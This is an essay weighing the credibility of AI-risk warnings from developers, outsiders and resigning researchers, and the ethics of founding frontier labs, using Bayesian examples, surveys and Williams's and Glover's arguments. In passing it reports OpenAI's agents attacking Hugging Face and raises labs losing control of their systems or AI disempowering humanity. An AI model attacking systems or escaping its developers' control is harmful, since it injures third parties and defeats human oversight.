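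Credibility here means how far a speaker's warning should move a reasonable listener. It depends on what the speaker knows, whether they would gain from the warning even if it were false, and what they give up by making it. If a speaker gives up a lot to make a warning, that is good evidence that they mean it, but they can still be wrong if they know little about the subject.

### How far a warning should move a listener

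Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious. To judge a warning, the listener needs to estimate how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were serious, and how likely if it weren't. The table uses invented numbers for three speakers.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's belief after the warning |
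|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| An outsider with little information | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% |
| An employee who gives up a job to warn | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% |

To see where the 13 percent comes from, imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The danger is serious in 100 of them, and the developer warns in 80 of those. The developer also warns in 540 of the other 900. So the danger is serious in 80 of the 620 worlds with a warning, or about 13 percent.

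The 0.8 is based on the assumption that a developer would see the danger early and usually say so. The 0.6 is based on the assumption that warnings also help the company when the danger isn't serious, by impressing investors, attracting worried recruits and encouraging rules that burden smaller rivals. A defender of the company would call 0.6 far too high, because warnings can scare off customers. If the figure were 0.2 instead, the listener's belief would rise to 31 percent. A harsh critic would say the company gives the same warnings whatever it knows, in which case the warnings shouldn't change anyone's belief.

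The chance that an outsider warns of a serious danger is set at 0.5 because someone with little information may miss a danger that appears only in unreleased models. The chance of a warning when the danger is not serious is set at 0.3, to allow for honest mistakes and for people whose donations or reputations depend on public alarm. A critic could set the two numbers equal for someone who has predicted disaster after every new model, in which case that person's warning would carry no information. An evaluator with access to a company's systems might warn with chance 0.7 if the danger is serious and 0.2 if not, and that warning would raise the listener's estimate of serious danger from 10 to 28 percent.

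The employee is the least likely of the three to warn, since most people who see a serious danger still keep their jobs. But the employee's warning carries far more weight, because very few people would give up a well-paid job over a danger they didn't believe in. A critic would dispute the 0.03, because people also resign out of exhaustion, after a quarrel or by mistake. If the true figure were 0.15, the listener's estimate would be 18 percent, not much higher than after hearing the uninformed outsider.

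These numbers describe one particular employee, but the public hears only about the people who leave. If 100 employees each had an independent 3 percent chance of resigning with a false alarm, the chance that at least one did would be 95 percent. A listener should also ask how many people stayed and what they think.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Benton

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express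 fear in private.

Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed. It was harder for him to know whether they were right, because pretraining research provides more evidence about how fast models improve than about whether safety methods will work. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

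The researcher's resignation from Anthropic cost him money. Mills reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but his warning could have lowered its value. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also gave up future pay because he was leaving the industry altogether. Mills contrasts him with Google researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

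Within two days, 100 million people had seen the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million views by September 13, 28 times the number for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. These counts don't show how many readers believed him, and many may not have.

Two people still at Anthropic then backed Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our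 lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported both statements.

Stanciuc points out that Hubinger's statement was neither a leak nor the complaint of a disgruntled employee on his way out. Agreeing that AI is dangerous was not very risky for him, because Anthropic has always presented itself as the lab most worried about it. Admitting that the company has no plan was more awkward, and therefore more credible, since people trust Anthropic with this work partly because they expect it to find one.

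Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is a personal judgment and may not rest on secret evidence. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, but the numbers are similar.

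Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed on Anthropic's safety team, vouched for Hubinger's sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He pointed out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. This makes it unlikely that Hubinger is exaggerating for profit. It also means he would probably have been worried whatever Anthropic's latest models were like, so his concern is weaker evidence about them.

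Benton had left Anthropic in late August and was about to join METR. He warned that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, and said Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. But his main complaint was that outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Readers can accept this without trusting his forecast. He proposed more disclosure and independent checks, which would let people judge the danger for themselves. METR would benefit from more demand for independent checks, but its interest is small compared with a developer's.

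If all three speakers in the table had warned independently, their warnings would raise the listener's belief from 10 to 71 percent. But Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at Anthropic and may have read the same research, so they could easily all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement, though strong evidence that people at Anthropic are worried, is therefore weaker evidence that the worry is justified.

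### Why Amodei met more suspicion

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, which paddo takes as a sign that the two never disputed the facts. They disagreed about how to respond. Coxon left and urged lab researchers to consider calling for different conditions, while Amodei stayed and proposed common rules for the industry.

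Amodei presumably knows more about Anthropic's models than Coxon did, but he also has far more to gain from being trusted. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public in June, and Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion.

Critics suggested self-interested motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned of regulatory capture and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that slows everyone equally can protect the companies already in front. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slowdown could suit companies that need to reassure investors about their costs.

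Karpf argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. This suggests that a delay would have made the warning more convincing. Karpf also doubts that anyone can read the essay neutrally, since people who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it and people who don't will see a sales pitch.

Noah and Karpf both want AI regulated, so their distrust of Amodei doesn't depend on thinking AI is safe. A company can persuade people that a danger is real without persuading them that the company should design the remedy. That limits p, because an alarmed government may adopt different rules from those the company proposes, or no rules at all.

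Anthropic's training delay in November was a more costly signal than an essay, but the company's shares rose on the news. If investors reward restraint, it costs the company less and should do less to persuade a skeptic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes staff changes that are harder to explain as publicity. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

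The next day, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some of the strongest distrust comes from people who share his fear. Earlier in November, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans don't trust AI experts much. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* describes a study that rated groups of scientists on a five-point scale. AI scientists averaged 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists and 2.85 to 2.93 for scientists in general. Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in views of AI, but 31 percent of the variation in views of climate science. A warning about AI may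 therefore have a better chance of reaching both parties than one about climate, even though Americans trust AI scientists less.

A nationally representative online survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI isn't a polarized issue, but it did find partisan differences in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

"AI scientists" can mean professors or company employees, so these ratings don't show which of the two people would believe. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Their answers included international bodies, independent technology journalists, and researchers at universities and nonprofits. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies, so the people least able to check a developer's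 warning may be the most likely to believe it.

Companies may also be losing trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Young adults had also become more skeptical of how businesses use it.

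Two polls appeared shortly after the September warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so we can't use these figures to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the attack.

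Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two survey waves that used the same core questions and a panel recruited by probability sampling. The first covered 1,330 US adults in February and March, and the second covered 1,320 in June and July. Both came before Coxon resigned, so a third wave could show whether opinion changed afterward, but not why it changed.

Researchers could test credibility directly by showing the same warning to randomly chosen groups, telling one that it came from a chief executive, another that it came from a professor, and a third that it came from an employee who had just resigned. The difference in how far each group changed its mind would measure the speaker's effect. Legislators' staff would be worth testing too, because the people who write laws may value inside knowledge more than the public does.

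### What insiders can't say

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent a good deal of time agreeing with the company on what he could publish. The terms are fairly generous. He can write freely about subjects other than his work there if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. But he needs the company's approval to write about his own work there, which is the work he knows best.

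Carlsmith expects other pressures too. Colleagues may disapprove of what an employee writes, and spending every day with them may change the employee's views. Owning shares can make people less willing to push for anything that would hurt sales. This matters most for people with influence over safety decisions. Carlsmith also thinks it was bad that Anthropic used secret agreements that forbade people to disparage it. Anthropic has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

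Confidentiality removes much of the advantage insiders have when they warn. Hubinger could tell the public his estimate of the risk, but an employee who published internal test results to support such an estimate could be fired. The public therefore gets an expert's opinion without the evidence behind it, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment did.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how contested the limits are. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three handled sensitive information outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9, after the researchers published a letter, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI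 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. ABC News reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also expressed fear that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

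Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI hasn't given more detail. But the dismissals could silence others even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A colleague who doesn't know which disclosure OpenAI objected to may tell evaluators as little as possible.

Fear of dismissal also makes an employee's silence less reassuring. With the numbers in the table, an employee who stays and says nothing should lower the listener's belief that the danger is serious from 10 percent to 7.4. Suppose the threat of dismissal cuts the chance of a warning from 0.3 to 0.1 if the danger is serious, and from 0.03 to 0.005 if it isn't. Silence then lowers the belief only to 9.1 percent. A warning would be more convincing than it would be without the threat, raising the belief to 69 percent, but the listener would be a third as likely to hear one if the danger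 were serious.

### What outsiders can't see

A developer can answer almost any outside warning by saying that the critic hasn't seen the latest model or the safeguards around it. The reply may be true, and the critic usually can't check. An outsider may also spend months studying a problem that the company has already fixed, or miss a new one.

Resigning doesn't fully solve this, because people who leave often still have to keep the company's secrets. Neither Coxon's posts nor Benton's essay contained unpublished data about a model. Coxon and Benton gained freedom to criticize, but the public still had to rely largely on their word.

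Outsiders need less credibility if they publish evidence that anyone can check. If a university group shows that an open-weight model deceives its users, and other groups replicate the result, listeners hardly need to trust the first group. METR's detailed August report on the Hugging Face attack did something similar for an event inside a company, but METR could write it only because OpenAI had invited it in.

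### Saving warnings for when they count

Carlsmith suggests that a leading developer's warnings about misalignment may be unusually credible because of its position in the industry. He concludes that Anthropic should use its "crying danger" points wisely. People learn to ignore a company that sounds the alarm about every new model.

Suppose a company warns 90 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. A listener who put the chance of serious danger at 10 percent would raise it to only 11 percent after a warning. If the company waits for stronger evidence, and so warns 60 percent of the time when the danger is serious and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning would raise the listener's estimate to 57 percent. But the company would then stay silent in 40 percent of the cases where the danger is serious, up from 10 percent.

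Waiting to warn makes sense if the warning has to persuade a government to take one drastic step, but less sense if several early warnings would lead to modest precautions. A company that loses sales whenever it raises the alarm can also keep telling itself that the right moment hasn't come. Carlsmith thought he would probably be more vocal than Anthropic about the risk of losing control of AI, though he found the considerations complicated.

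Publishing regular risk reports makes a company less dependent on having its warnings believed. If it reports the same measurements every few months, readers can see changes for themselves, and the company doesn't have to decide each time whether to issue a warning. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports shows that someone independent still needs to check the measurements.

### Whether a former insider's credibility lasts

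A former employee's knowledge of how a company makes decisions stays current longer than their knowledge of its models, at least while the same people run it. What the employee gave up by resigning stays the same, but listeners may discount it if the speaker later earns money or fame from leaving. Scientific standing can last much longer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and journalists still put his name in the headline of a 2026 report on an open letter about AI.

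Benton's route may preserve credibility better than leaving the field. An evaluator with access to several companies can keep learning about new models without depending on any of them for a salary. Coxon is more independent, but he will be able to say less and less about the labs' current work.

These former insiders could speak from experience only because they had worked at a lab, which is an argument against telling every worried person to stay away. If all safety-minded employees followed Bengio's advice to leave, the public might hear many convincing warnings at once, but fewer people would remain inside to notice the next danger.

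The credibility of former insiders is a much weaker argument for founding a lab, because existing labs already produce them. Coxon worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, and Leike's warning also came out of his time at OpenAI. Joining a lab in order to leave it wouldn't work well either, because a resignation planned in advance is weaker evidence of what the person found there.

Suppose the founders and their money could have removed 0.6 points of risk by working outside (o), and 0.2 of those points depend on help from credible former insiders. If no worried person had ever worked at any lab, o would fall to 0.4, and the right side of the base example would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. Abstaining would still be better, by 0.1 points. If only this one lab had never existed, o would fall by less, because former employees of other labs could still help.

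## Whether better outcomes are enough to justify building

Some people would refuse to build frontier AI even if building it lowered the total risk of catastrophe, after counting its effect on rivals and the outside work it displaces. They think it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, even when somebody else would otherwise build a more dangerous version. The formula leaves out this objection because it compares only outcomes. Consequentialists, who judge an act entirely by its results, would say the formula omits nothing that matters.

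### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a choice much like the one facing a lab's founders in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the job will go to a chemist without such scruples who would probably push the research harder. He admits he is making the offer partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

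According to utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism whose goal is the most happiness, George should accept. Williams concluded that this answer is wrong and blamed the doctrine of negative responsibility, according to which people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, whether George or someone else does the research matters only if it changes the results. Williams thought a moral theory should also give weight to the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions.

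Williams's main argument concerned integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. George may have built his life partly around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts this commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects George to give it up if doing so would produce better results overall. Williams objected that George's actions would then no longer come from his own convictions.

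The Pomona College lecture notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) give the utilitarian reply that people should also ask whether their commitments are worth having. Integrity can't settle whether to build AI, because builders have commitments too. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe and thinks this requires a frontier lab might feel as alienated by staying out as George would by making weapons.

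The older chemist's argument is close to Anthropic's, but George has a better excuse than a lab's founder. He would fill an existing job, while a founder adds a competitor. He can also do good by working slowly, since the other man would have worked faster. A frontier lab that works slowly soon falls behind and loses much of the influence that was supposed to justify building it. And George seems to have no other job available, whereas Anthropic's founders could have worked on safety elsewhere.

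George's position is harder in another respect, because he opposes the purpose of the laboratory. Anthropic's founders think AI could do great good if it is safe, so building it need not violate their convictions. Williams's argument applies more strongly to an engineer who believes nobody should be building such systems yet and builds them anyway.

### Glover's reply to the excuse

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examines the excuse that someone else will do the job. Glover imagines a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but correctly points out that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber.

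Glover defended consequentialism, so he didn't reply that some jobs are forbidden whatever the results. He argued instead that the scientist has probably overlooked some of the results:

- The scientist could look for more useful research, which the person who would replace him might never have chosen to do.
- Accepting the job makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle makes it a little less so, and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
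- If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.
- His choice may influence other people, whose choices influence still others. Glover calls this a spiral.

Glover admits that these effects don't always outweigh the reasons for accepting. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But founders of a frontier lab are rarely obscure, so their refusal would have more influence. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", and a well-known researcher who turned down a fortune might ease that pressure on younger ones.

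People also excuse themselves by saying that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each of whom has a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, or one lunch in total. In Derek Parfit's later version, retold in New Statesman (2025), a thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount.

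In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Samin attacks a similar excuse. He doubts that the public would forgive Anthropic for arguing that other companies were already risking everyone's lives, so "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low". Glover's principle supports his objection if each lab adds to the danger, but not if a lab's rivals would have made the same progress without it. People easily confuse the excuse that they added little harm with the excuse that others would have done the same anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) separates the two.

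Even the second excuse is weaker when the labs are considered as a group. In the earlier example, three labs together made 14 points of progress a year. If their shares were equal, removing any one lab would reduce progress by about 0.9 points, but removing all three would reduce it by 8, or about 2.7 per lab. Someone who divides responsibility for the joint result equally will therefore blame each lab for almost three times as much progress as someone who considers the labs one at a time.

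### The objection from imposed risk

Critics of building can put their objection as an argument with two premises:

1. Building frontier AI imposes a grave risk on people who have not consented to it.
2. Imposing such a risk is wrong, even to prevent a greater risk that others would impose.
3. Therefore, building frontier AI is wrong.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

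The first premise is plausible to anyone who shares the founders' fears. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. We let strangers impose small risks on us when they drive, but most of us also use the roads and can vote for governments that change the traffic laws. Someone in a poor country may never use AI and have no say over American companies.

The premise is harder to defend for a single model. A lab could say that it will train only models like Anthropic's from July 2026, whose catastrophic risk METR also judged low, and stop before building dangerous ones. But the lab might still help rivals build dangerous models sooner, and the defense fails if it wouldn't stop. The chance that it keeps its commitments, k, therefore matters to the moral argument as well as to the formula.

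The public could perhaps consent to the risk of building frontier AI, but people who fail to stop a danger haven't necessarily agreed to it. In a forum discussion of Samin's posts, one critic of the labs said that building might be less clearly wrong if a company loudly announced that it was making a potential doomsday machine, asked the public to shut its industry down, and lobbied hard for this. Another participant compared this to asking for consent. But if you tell your neighbors that you keep explosives in your basement and they do nothing, they haven't given you permission to keep them there.

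### Whether preventing a greater risk is an excuse

The second premise is that good results are not always enough. Kagan (2011) notes that people often support this position with cases in which harming one person for the greater good seems wrong, even though the results are good overall.

The critic in the forum discussion gave a similar case. If several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method that is slightly less likely to work. A defender of building replied that Anthropic doesn't intend to kill anyone and is more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that surgeons need the patient's consent.

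But surgeons also operate on unconscious patients who would otherwise die. A surgeon who refused because she didn't want to be the one who killed the patient would seem to care too much about keeping her hands clean. Or suppose a wildfire has a 50 percent chance of destroying a village. A firefighter could cut the total risk to 20 percent by burning a strip of land in the wildfire's path, but half of that 20 percent would come from her own fire. If there is no time to ask the villagers, most of us would want her to set the fire.

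In both cases, the people who bear the new risk also benefit from the protection, unlike the one person killed to save five. Extinction is similar because it threatens everyone. If a lab lowers the total chance of extinction, it lowers that chance for everyone alive, including people who never agreed to its work. This is the best moral argument for building, though it doesn't cover smaller harms, such as lost jobs, that fall on only some people.

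The surgeon and the firefighter also have excuses that a lab may lack. The patient and the villagers can't answer in time, but the public can be asked about AI, even if asking is slow. Other experts can check whether surgery or a controlled fire usually helps, but nobody can check a lab's estimate in the same way. The lab's founders may also become very rich if they decide to build, which is a reason to trust their estimate less.

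Williams uses his second example to ask whether refusing can be self-indulgent. Jim, a botanist visiting a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim kills one of them. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The prisoners beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that the answer was obvious.

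A utilitarian might call Jim's refusal squeamish. Williams replied that the utilitarian is only inviting Jim to treat his moral feelings as unpleasant experiences, when they may express a belief that the act is wrong. Glover partly agreed, but thought people can examine such feelings and set some aside without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist raised as a churchgoer may feel guilt about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore it.

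Glover gave the name "Solzhenitsyn principle" to the idea that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He objected that it relies on a disputed moral difference between causing a death and knowingly allowing one. He also distinguished judging an act from judging a person. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a prisoner and still think he should have shot him. Similarly, someone can think a company's founders are sincere and brave but were wrong to found it.

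Jim's case counts against an absolute version of the second premise, but it gives only limited support for building. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a lab's founders have to guess what their rivals would do. The prisoners also want Jim to accept, while most of the people at risk from AI haven't asked for the lab's help.

The critic's best reason for a firm rule is that people predict complicated consequences badly, especially when they want a particular answer. They may therefore do better by refusing to lie, steal or build doomsday machines even when an exception looks beneficial. The defender replied that the two sides would still disagree about consequences, only now those of following the rule. Common rules developed in ordinary life, where doing nothing is usually fairly safe, and they may work badly when disaster could happen anyway.

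The defender also compared AI to nuclear weapons, which endanger everyone but which a country might reasonably keep while its enemies have them. Samin answers that a country wants nuclear weapons to avoid being wiped out, and that two countries with them have reason not to use them. AI companies, however, have a commercial reason to keep developing more dangerous systems. The comparison therefore works better for a government that fears a rival's AI than for a startup deciding whether to enter the market.

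The second premise is too strong if it allows no exceptions. A weaker, more plausible version is that imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is wrong unless it clearly makes those same people safer, there is no time to ask them, and there is no safer way to protect them. Building could pass that test in principle, but the founders would have to show much more than a small advantage by their own estimates.

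### If every lab reasons the same way

Another objection is to the reasoning itself. Suppose three labs would each prefer that nobody raced, but each races because it expects the others to, and so proves the others right. According to the argument from shared policies, each lab should instead act as it wants all of them to act, which means not racing.

In everyday life, people make this argument by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doubted that the question adds anything. Citing the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if the only scientists who did so were those whose jobs would otherwise go to someone equally qualified, the result would be much the same as if they had refused. Using this test without considering what others will do can be dangerous.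 A country might disarm because it wants every country to disarm, and then be destroyed by one that didn't.

A more sophisticated version of the argument is that if two labs' leaders think alike, one leader's decision to stop is evidence that the other will stop too, even if they never speak. Some decision theorists think a rational person should take this into account. Carlsmith replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so Anthropic can't make them stop by adopting the policy it wants everyone to follow.

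Carlsmith's reply shows that partial restraint could be worthwhile even if a few determined companies keep racing. In the example of the three labs, progress falls from 14 points a year to 6 if they all stop, so the next 28 points would take about 4.7 years instead of two. But less careful companies would be in front when dangerous AI arrived. Whether the extra 2.7 years are worth it depends on how well the world would use them and how much worse the new leaders would be.

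Other developers' determination to race may also be weaker than it sounds. Carlsmith wrote in 2025, before the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. Those companies may not act on it, and other developers could refuse. But a company that says it will race regardless may only mean that it will race while everyone else does, and it might choose differently if its main rivals stopped.

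The best policy for all the labs to share is probably to stop if enough others verifiably stop, and meanwhile to help bring that about. A lab that follows this policy can keep building without the inconsistency that critics complain of. But it can't use its rivals' behavior as an excuse while opposing the rules that would restrain them. Fairness also supports this policy. Glover gives the example of a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the work harder for everyone else. A lab that keeps racing while its rivals pause similarly benefits from a sacrifice it won't share.

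### A company's responsibility and an employee's

An employee can act rightly even if the company shouldn't exist, because the company's leaders decide whether to train a frontier model, while the employee decides only whether and how to help. Carlsmith thinks one person's good work can outweigh the harm of strengthening a bad institution, but he recognizes that good results might not make the job morally permissible. His intuition is that it is permissible for at least some safety researchers he knows, though he doesn't try to prove it.

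The critic in the forum discussion took a harsher view, arguing that an official who handles paperwork for a political party that commits genocide shares responsibility even without wanting the genocide. That seems right if the paperwork helps the party carry out its plan, but wrong if the official secretly uses the job to help victims escape. An employee's responsibility depends on what the work does, what the employee knows, and what they could refuse to do.

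Safety work can be acceptable or wrong. A doctor in a prison where guards torture people may treat the injured, but she shouldn't certify that a prisoner is healthy enough for more torture. A safety researcher who finds a dangerous flaw is like the doctor treating the injured. One who signs off on a model she believes should never have been trained is closer to the doctor certifying the prisoner, even if her tests were excellent. An engineer who makes training faster has less of an excuse than either researcher, because the work directly brings the danger closer.

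Carlsmith thinks everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should confront the serious chance that the company will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it. He also worries that his joining will make the company look more trustworthy than he believes it is, and he published his reservations partly to prevent this. One reader objected that he had ignored an obvious alternative, working against the companies by promoting an international treaty. An employee who could do equally good work outside the company has less justification for staying.

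Employees also can't leave all the moral judgment to their leaders. Samin urges Anthropic's staff to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and to ask whether the company's actions fit the goals they think it has. An employee can act on this without resigning, for example by refusing a task or asking to see the evidence behind a lobbying position.

### What changes if there is a moral limit

Someone who accepts a moral limit first has to decide which options it permits, and can then use the formula to compare them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted lab would remove 0.3 points more risk than abstaining. A restrained lab that stayed slightly behind its rivals and campaigned for binding limits would remove 0.1 points more than abstaining. Someone with no moral limit would choose the unrestricted lab. Someone who permits building only under those restrictions would choose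 the restrained lab, and someone who rules out building altogether would abstain.

Someone who rules out building as wrong would refuse even if rivals would have made all of the lab's progress anyway. They still have to decide how to do the most good without building, whether by testing models, pressing for laws or doing research. The same principle may restrict that work too. If they refuse to build because high stakes don't excuse wrongdoing, they can't use high stakes to justify lying to the public about AI's dangers.

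If the unrestricted lab would have lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, an absolute limit against building it means accepting 24 million more expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Many people who believe in moral limits think those limits can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. But they would need good evidence that building saves those lives, and an estimated gain of 0.3 points isn't enough when the formula's inputs are so uncertain. A person might therefore require an expected gain of at least one point before overriding the limit, and neither of these labs would meet that threshold.

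## Which answers favor which strategy

An absolute moral limit rules out building, whatever else a person believes. People who hold no such limit have to combine their answers to several questions, and those answers often favor different strategies. For each of five strategies, the table gives the answer to each question that most favors it. Joining without endorsing means working for a frontier developer while doubting that the company should exist or approving of only part of what it does.

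| Question | Build a frontier lab | Join without endorsing | Evaluate from outside | Press for law or a halt | Build a different kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would others build it anyway? | Yes, as soon and less safely | Yes, whether or not one more person joins | Yes, but they will admit evaluators | If one lab stops, yes; if all stop, no | Yes, but they might adopt a safer design |
| What does another competitor do to the race? | Little, or it calms rivals | One employee barely affects it | Speeds it up, but inspection builds trust | Speeds it up, and only common rules can stop that | Speeds it up, so stay off the frontier |
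| Does a leader set norms? | Yes, upward | Yes, and staff help choose them | Only if someone checks | Weakly, or downward | Yes, so one adopter may be enough |
| Will a lab keep its commitments? | Yes, even at a high cost | More often if worried people work there | Only while someone is watching | Not under pressure | Not while it depends on sales |
| Does regulation need insiders? | Yes, and careful ones are scarce | Yes, but existing labs can supply them | Access is enough | No, political will is scarcer | Little bearing |
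| How much time is left? | Little, if the lab already exists | Little | Little, if access is already agreed | A lot, or a crisis is near | Five years or more |
| Who is believed? | A company with much to lose | People who can later resign | Experts with access and no stake | Independent scientists and former insiders | Whoever can show a working system |
| Can better outcomes justify building? | Yes | Perhaps not, but they can justify safety work inside | No, but testing is permissible | No | No, unless the design itself is safe |

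One row can outweigh the rest, so counting the cells you agree with is a poor way to choose. For example, someone who accepts every answer in the "build" column except the one about commitments has a weak case for building, because k multiplies all of the lab's gains.

### How five people answer

Karnofsky and Carlsmith work at Anthropic, Benton left Anthropic for METR, and Bengio runs LawZero. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, favored an early slowdown, enforced by limits on the computing power companies may use for training. His answers come from his comments on Karnofsky's essay. The table summarizes what each person has written, and a blank means the person doesn't address the question in those texts.

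| Question | Karnofsky | Carlsmith | Benton | Bengio | Habryka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would others build it anyway? | Yes, and some would welcome a rival's pause | Some would, whatever anyone else does | | That doesn't justify it, since nobody is ready to build it safely | China would steal a powerful model anyway |
| Another competitor's effect | | Harmful, but outweighed in Anthropic's case | Competition makes every lab neglect safety | Safety teams aren't slowing the race enough | |
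| Does a leader set norms? | Yes, by what it does more than by its policy's wording | Yes | Independent checks could shift incentives | | Conditional promises to pause have failed |
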